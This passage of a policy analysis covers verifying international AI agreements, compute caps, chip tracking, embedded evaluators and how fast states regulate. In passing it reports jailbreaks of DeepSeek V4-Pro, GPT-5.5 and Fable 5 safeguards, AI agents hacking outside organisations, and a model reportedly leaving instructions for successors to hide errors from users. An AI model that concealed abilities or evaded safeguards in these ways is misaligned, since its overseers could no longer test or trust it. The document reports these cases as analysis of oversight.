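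Findings spread quickly. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google, according to Lawfare. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them from doing their own research. Leaders can also learn from followers, especially those that publish their models.

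The evidence on model outputs is stronger but contested. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had also distilled its GLM-5.2 model from American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported this as an unproven claim, and Z.ai did not respond.

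Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's computing power go several times further, which probably isn't enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage. Distillation also works badly for long tasks, where a model has to recover from its own mistakes. A follower that relied on it could score well on benchmarks while being further behind than it looked, and would stall sooner if the leaders stopped releasing models.

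GLM-5.3 is a reason not to count on that. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from later training. Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". A follower can evidently gain a dangerous skill without a new base model, though nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of the later training drew on the outputs of American models.

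*America First* asks what proportion of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. That is the most useful number here, but it is missing. If the proportion is high, the paper suggests, American companies could slow everyone by holding back releases while continuing to develop models internally. That might preserve their lead, but it would not slow their own research.

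### Who stands outside which commitment

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. This table shows each company's position on the code in August 2025, when the first signatories were announced, alongside the White House Accord and the Seoul commitments.

| | Accord (2026) | EU code (2025) | Seoul (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
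| **OpenAI, Anthropic, Google** | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| **Meta** | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| **xAI** | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |
| **Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral** | Not among the six | Signed | Signed |
| **Z.ai** | Not among the six | Not a signatory | Signed |
| **DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI** | Not among the six | Not signatories | Not signatories |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. Refusing did not exempt either company from the AI Act, whose duties also apply to non-signatories. Both later signed the Accord, which has no legal force. They therefore seem to have objected to particular obligations, and their objections are little evidence of whether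 either would accept a binding limit that also applied to its rivals.

The Accord was an American agreement, and Chinese companies may never have had the chance to sign it, so their absence doesn't necessarily mean they refused. Governments also leave gaps in coverage. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a separate White House framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

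### What Chinese developers have promised and done

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research. These promises resemble those American companies made to the White House in 2023, and neither set limits how fast companies develop AI. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025, publishing a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control.

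Chinese developers also face binding rules. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules focus mainly on content and exempt models not offered to the Chinese public. The Chinese government can therefore delay a release, but these rules would not stop a dangerous training run.

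Z.ai has a mixed record on safety. It signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, then missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. Yet on 14 August 2026, four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause in training, Z.ai said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners had access during the delay. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, believed that no Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

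*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights and acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The delay gave defenders some time to prepare but did not keep the capability from anyone for long.

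Other Chinese developers have been less cautious. British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not block the development of attacks, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again. Open-weight developers can reply that refusals also hinder legitimate security work. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, guardrails on American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2.

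### Chips, markets and other levers

The United States first restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. The restrictions should matter a great deal because training now depends so heavily on chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to computing power, and only modestly to shared methods or company secrets. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chip controls probably explain part of that difference, but American companies also have far more money. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, who has little reason to make American policy look successful, has said that the gap in AI may be widening.

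The controls have leaked, though. According to AEI, the chairman at a congressional hearing cited a $2.5 billion smuggling case that he said would be the largest export-control violation in American history. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad through the cloud, and it is too early to judge the restrictions on remote access that Washington imposed in November 2026. Some of the leakage was legal. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips to comply with the first controls, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on them. In December 2025 Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

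Limited computing power has encouraged Chinese developers to compete in other ways. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) argues that publishing their models has helped them stay close to the frontier, because wide use leads to further improvements. Anthropic claims that stopping both chip evasion and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would profit from such a lead, so its estimate needs independent support. If the estimate is right, American developers could pause for six months even if followers borrowed nothing from them.

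Restricting access to models has worked less well so far. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic had cut off companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever the companies were based. Five months later, Anthropic complained about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Market access has hardly restrained Chinese developers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 their open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They were also cheap. In AISI's tests, an attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the older American model it matched. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that some American officials want to blacklist the companies or warn businesses against their models, but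 also that Washington's unpredictable approach to granting access to advanced American models is driving users towards Chinese ones.

Chip controls are thus the only measure that has plausibly slowed followers, and no measure is known to have persuaded a follower to accept a safety limit. The ozone treaty combined trade penalties with payments to poorer members, which has not been tried for frontier AI. Chips would probably be the most attractive incentive for a Chinese developer. But in Gan's example, extra computing power lets a follower catch up much sooner, so the leader would have less time to respond if the follower took the chips and broke its promise.

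## Technical tests of whether AI commitments can be checked

A leader can respond to a broken promise only if it finds out in time. A promise to limit huge training runs is easier to check than a promise to limit work on new ideas, because a huge training run leaves far more evidence.

| What the promise limits | What a breach leaves behind | Why a breach could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Chips, buildings and electricity use | Better algorithms need fewer chips |
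| **Model capability** | Results on tests | The tests may fail to bring out an ability |
| **Internal use** | Usage logs and busy chips | The chips may seem to be serving customers |
| **Pace of research** | Experiments, staff and internal messages | A finding can exist only in someone's head |
| **Security** | Access records and the results of trial break-ins | A thief who copies a model takes nothing away |

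*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of checking promises that involve large amounts of computing into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether its known data centres did anything else, and whether it has hidden ones. A developer that wants to cheat will do so in whichever of these areas inspectors are worst at checking, so they need to be able to answer all four questions well.

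### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is, from the factory until its destruction. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to check the records. An international registry is only a proposal so far, but new chips should be fairly easy to register because so few companies can make them; only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. Cloud companies could also report on their customers, much as banks do, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this would miss developers with their own data centres.

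Checks on chip exports already include comparing a buyer's stated purpose with its usual business. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests adding a location test, in which trusted servers measure how quickly a chip replies. A chip much further away than it should be would take longer to reply. Export officials don't use this test yet, but they could build it from existing technology and use it without entering a data centre.

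Chips already in use are harder to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. Many of those may belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but a secret project would need only a fraction of that million.

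Satellites can search for data centres without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) separates such methods from those that need the other state's consent. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is roughly what 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips consume. The larger sites have cooling towers that look odd beside a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a large site on purpose, but they can't rule it out even for one with 100,000 chips.

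### How quickly a cap on compute weakens

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in practice, and a run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. A developer that wanted to reach the limit would need

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

A site with that many chips is hard to hide. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the same capability takes a third as much computing each year:

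| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operations for the same capability** | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| **Chips for a 100-day run** | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| **Power** | 29 MW | 10 MW | 3 MW |

If the cap stayed at 10²⁶, after two years developers could legally train a model that would originally have taken nine times the permitted compute. Lowering the cap each year would prevent this, but after about one year satellites might miss a forbidden run. One of the sites that the classifier missed drew 3.2 megawatts, the power used by 3,200 chips.

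A higher starting cap would keep banned runs detectable by satellite for longer, but it would also permit more dangerous models. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban runs above 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size takes about 290,000 chips for 100 days and would stay detectable by satellite for about three years.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can prevent a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that people can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. This approach makes sense for hacking, where defenders can repair software, but it would help less against a system nobody could control, because there may be no defence to prepare.

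### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft depends much less on satellites. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which only about 290 chips could perform in 100 days, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about four times the limit. The draft would require chips to be moved to monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Outside these sites, nobody could assemble more computing power than that of 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

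At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same chips could reach the same capability in under seven months. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research that would advance frontier AI or make the agreement harder to verify.

The treaty's ban on activities that "materially advance toward ASI", quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), is probably its hardest part to enforce. Inspectors would need a much more precise list of forbidden activities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests they would know roughly what and whom to watch, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can do frontier research. But the paper also expects AI to automate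 research, and watching the human experts would then reveal less.

### Watching what known chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. A chip's current varies with its work, so a sensor on its power supply can help distinguish training from ordinary use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia chip with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector learned the patterns of permitted work and flagged work that didn't match them. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. In a continuous test, it also caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Two earlier detectors, which had learned from examples of training, were 97 and 98 per cent accurate, but one caught only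 43 per cent of training disguised in a way it had not seen before.

These are laboratory results for one chip and a very small model. If every chip produced false alarms at the same rate, 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating. The detector also depends on recordings of the permitted work, and Kimpson found that an operator who tampered with them could disable detection without setting off an alarm.

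Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. Devices would record a sample of the data that chips exchange, and analysts would compare it with what the declared work should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to give inspectors raw evidence of how an operator uses its chips, but it does not address undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest version of network monitoring would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. Fitting a sensor or network device to every chip could take millions of devices. Fitting one to each server rack would take far fewer but would be less precise.

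Inspectors could also repeat part of a training run, an idea that researchers have studied since at least 2021. It would work like this:

1. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training, together with the data and code.
2. The inspectors choose a stretch of the run at random.
3. They start from the first snapshot, on computers they trust, and check that they arrive at roughly the next one.

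Repeating 1 per cent of a training run would take about 1 per cent of its computing power. A match supports what the developer declared about that run but doesn't rule out a second, undeclared one. Inspectors would also need power readings to account for the rest of the chips' time, and further tests to detect faked records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses a related check for models in use, in which a repeated answer should match the original exactly.

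The chips could do some of the checking. Some already have secure boot, which restricts them to approved system software, and Confidential Computing, which lets an agreed program examine encrypted data without revealing it to the other side. Britain's AISI has used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model confidentially. A chip could also sign a record of everything it ran, but that record would be only as trustworthy as the chip. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features in 2024. Manufacturers typically can't fix hardware flaws after they have made a chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

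### What employees can reveal

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and governments already use them to enforce other rules. They could cover every promise in the first table, including those on security, since employees know whether their company follows its own precautions. Large AI projects also have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. Anyone cheating could rely on a small, carefully chosen group, but any plan to deceive the inspectors' devices would increase the number of people who know.

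Employees have to feel safe enough to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The fear he described is a reason to include whistleblower protections in an agreement, whichever account of the dismissals is correct.

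### The embedded evaluators

Amodei and Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Until then, outsiders had seen much less. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages missing from the public one, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

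CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* says that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms in detail.

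| | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models and data |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots and records of that run |
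| **Transluce at OpenAI** | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and data |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access", not further defined |

METR's position at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with employees who are not on an approved list. Thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what another party to an agreement would most want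 to know. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo's starting date was still unknown in mid-November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

The evaluators' freedom to publish matters as much as their access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't block METR's findings, and METR may dispute a redaction in public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported claims by two unnamed people that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all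 its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place inspectors inside the largest banks, but banks, unlike AI companies, don't choose their inspectors. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. If companies can meet the Accord's demand for outside assessment on terms like these, rivals and foreign governments will learn little from the assessments.

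### What inspectors could check within a few years

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal technical methods don't exist yet, but argue that states can often make up for this by granting more access, for example by letting inspectors into data centres. Baker and colleagues agree that methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but they expect cheats to get round methods based on chips and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. An agreement about very large training runs could therefore start with inspectors at known sites, if governments wanted one, though several other promises would be harder to check.

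Small or distributed training is mainly a way to avoid detection by people searching for buildings. Registered chips stay in the registry when they are spread over many sites, and using more sites may involve more people who could report the project. The main gap is chips that nobody registered at the start.

A stronger objection is that these checks could miss research done by AI systems. A company could promise not to let AI systems develop their successors, then run thousands of AI researchers on chips that appear to be answering customers. A power sensor that can tell training from ordinary use would not show whether the chips were serving customers or doing research. Evaluators with access to usage logs might find out, but automation would also leave fewer human witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, though a developer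 could leave that training out.

Limits on capability are hard to verify because tests that show what a model does can't prove what it is unable to do. If a model recognised a test and hid an ability, its developer would look compliant. Concealment is a practical concern, since The Geek reports that OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users. Tests for concealment are also immature. In 2025 AISI criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Ordinary safeguards can be hard to confirm too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final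 version.

Finally, inspections can expose secrets, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Giving inspectors continuous access requires the least new technology but could reveal the most. Sealed devices and Confidential Computing would protect secrets better but need more work. Anthropic and METR had to negotiate over redactions even though both are American and had worked together before. MIRI's draft supports separate checks by the United States and China, so neither would have to trust an outside inspector, but each would have to accept scrutiny from its main rival. Monitoring costs also affect how long an agreement can last. In Gan's model, countries can sustain a pause only while the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving that cost lets the pause last until month 31.8.

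## How fast states have acted compared with AI development

Inspectors can't enter a data centre unless a law or treaty allows it. The fifth assumption, that states will act in time, therefore depends on how fast governments can make such rules. Several governments have now taken AI rules from proposal to enforcement, so we can measure how long that takes.

### From proposal to duty

| | Proposed | Adopted | Main duties for developers begin | Months from proposal to duties |
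|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China's generative AI measures** | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| **California's SB 53** | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| **EU AI Act (general-purpose models)** | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| **US AI Kill Switch Act** | July 2026 | Still in committee | – | – |

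China was fastest because its internet regulator could issue the measures, which mainly govern content, without a vote in the legislature.

California's twelve months make the state look slightly faster than it was. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and the weaker SB 53 took effect 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to a summary of an article by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Illinois's SB 315 will go further by requiring annual independent audits, but only from 2028.

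The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the draft contained little about general-purpose models. Lawmakers added most of the rules for those models during the negotiations. The rules then applied for a year before the Commission could investigate, order corrections or impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. It gained those powers on 2 August 2026, more than five years after proposing the Act.

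The EU moved much faster when it wanted to postpone part of the act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes, on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines for "high-risk" systems. Developers of systems for purposes such as hiring, education and biometrics now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before. For AI built into regulated products, the deadline is 2 August 2028. The EU published the change nine days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, so companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from the delay.

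The postponement shows that a date in an adopted law can still change, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI than it might seem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the postponement did not directly affect the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident and fine companies $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in committee,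 and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been in another committee since May 2025.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of frontier developers, to add audits and disclosure for AI that helps build its successors. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto what passes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

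### What AI did in the same months

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted as the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, five days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Tasks became about 60 times as long while the EU finished its law and waited for the first duties. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. By May 2026, three months before the Commission could fine anyone, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more and warned that its tests were unreliable beyond 16 hours.

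Recent estimates suggest that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If that continued, it would grow eightfold in the twelve months California needed to act and about 45-fold in New York's 22 months. With a doubling time of seven months, which is closer to the average since 2019, it would grow about threefold and ninefold.

AI models set new records faster than legislatures pass laws. On an index kept by the company Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead in early September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, released 19 days after Astra, overtook both. No legislature could respond to each new model, but it doesn't have to, because a rule such as a duty to report incidents also applies to later models. However, a law that addresses only the dangers known when it was drafted may not cover new ones.

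Task length is also a poor measure of danger. A model that can work for 16 hours is not necessarily 270 times as dangerous as one that can work for 3.5 minutes, and METR's tasks are mostly in software, where AI is strong. The comparison shows how much a technology can change while a bill is pending, but not how soon a catastrophe could happen.

### How long regulators take elsewhere

After a law passes, an agency often has to write detailed rules, which can take years. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, timed all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010. They took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Finishing a standard after OSHA had published the proposal took 39 months on average.

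These averages include only the standards that OSHA finished, so they leave out its rule for silica dust, which staff began in 1997, were still working on at the time of the audit, and completed in 2016. But OSHA is unusually slow. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that it takes 50 per cent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and several times as long as some other agencies. At that ratio, the EPA would still average about five years.

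Legislators can shorten the delay. Congress or a court set deadlines for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those nine took 55 months on average, while the other 49 must have averaged about 100. Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days to produce its rules, but GAO found no OSHA standard that took less than 15 months.

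The same audit found that OSHA could issue emergency standards without the usual process but had not done so since 1983, because it struggled to gather the evidence the law required. In November 2021, during the Covid pandemic, OSHA used this power to require large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested. The Supreme Court blocked the rule two months later.

### Staff, money and access

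Agencies also need to hire people who understand the technology and to get access to models before their public release. Three bodies do most of this work in the West.

| | Size | Legal powers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Office** | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit | Can demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines | Disputed |
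| **UK AI Security Institute (AISI)** | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year | None of its own | Yes, by agreement with companies |
| **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at NIST** | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | None of its own | Yes, by agreement with companies |

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* took its staff numbers from a reply to the European Parliament, and Forkast reports that further hiring would bring the total to about 165. But the office has many other duties, and a study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The office has also had difficulty recruiting. Transformer's earlier *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*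 found that it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, though it has since appointed the adviser.

AISI has less authority but probably more experience with frontier models. It advertises on its website that it has access to leading models before deployment. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that AISI's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined. They can tell a company about a gap but can't stop the model's release.

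The United States relies on a similar exchange of access for advice. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the order divided the testing among several security agencies, including the National Security Agency, and did not give CAISI the central role. Thirty days is long enough for useful tests but too short for Congress to act on the results, so a serious finding matters only if somebody already has the power to respond.

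### When states acted within days

States can act quickly under powers they already have. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The authority did not need a law on AI because it acted under a European privacy law that had applied since 2018, but it could only raise objections that the privacy law covered.

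Aviation regulators have a stronger version of this power. In March 2019 the American regulator grounded the Boeing 737 Max three days after a crash in Ethiopia. But it had let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months after a similar crash in Indonesia, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The authority to ground the aircraft did not help until officials accepted that it was dangerous.

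The EU's first use of its new powers was also quick. The AI Office sent formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.) Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the office considered insufficient. If their answers are also inadequate,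 the office can evaluate the models itself. The requests do not themselves restrict any model, and nobody has reported a fine.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

The most forceful state action so far came from the Trump administration, which otherwise opposed AI regulation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

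A state was behind the suspension, and Anthropic is not the only source for this. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that an American official confirmed the order, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that it had ended.

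The government never published the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* gives a 2018 law on exports as the most likely basis. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about chips for China, but never one this broad about an AI model.

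*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the dispute. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, older and weaker models could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government has not published its own account.

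This case is good evidence for the optimists. A government that disliked regulation took a leading model away from its users within three days of release, and the company complied the same evening. But hundreds of millions of people already had access by then, and the order did not stop American staff from using the model inside Anthropic or the company from training the next one. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the order also barely reduced the danger.

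### The argument that slow adoption leaves time

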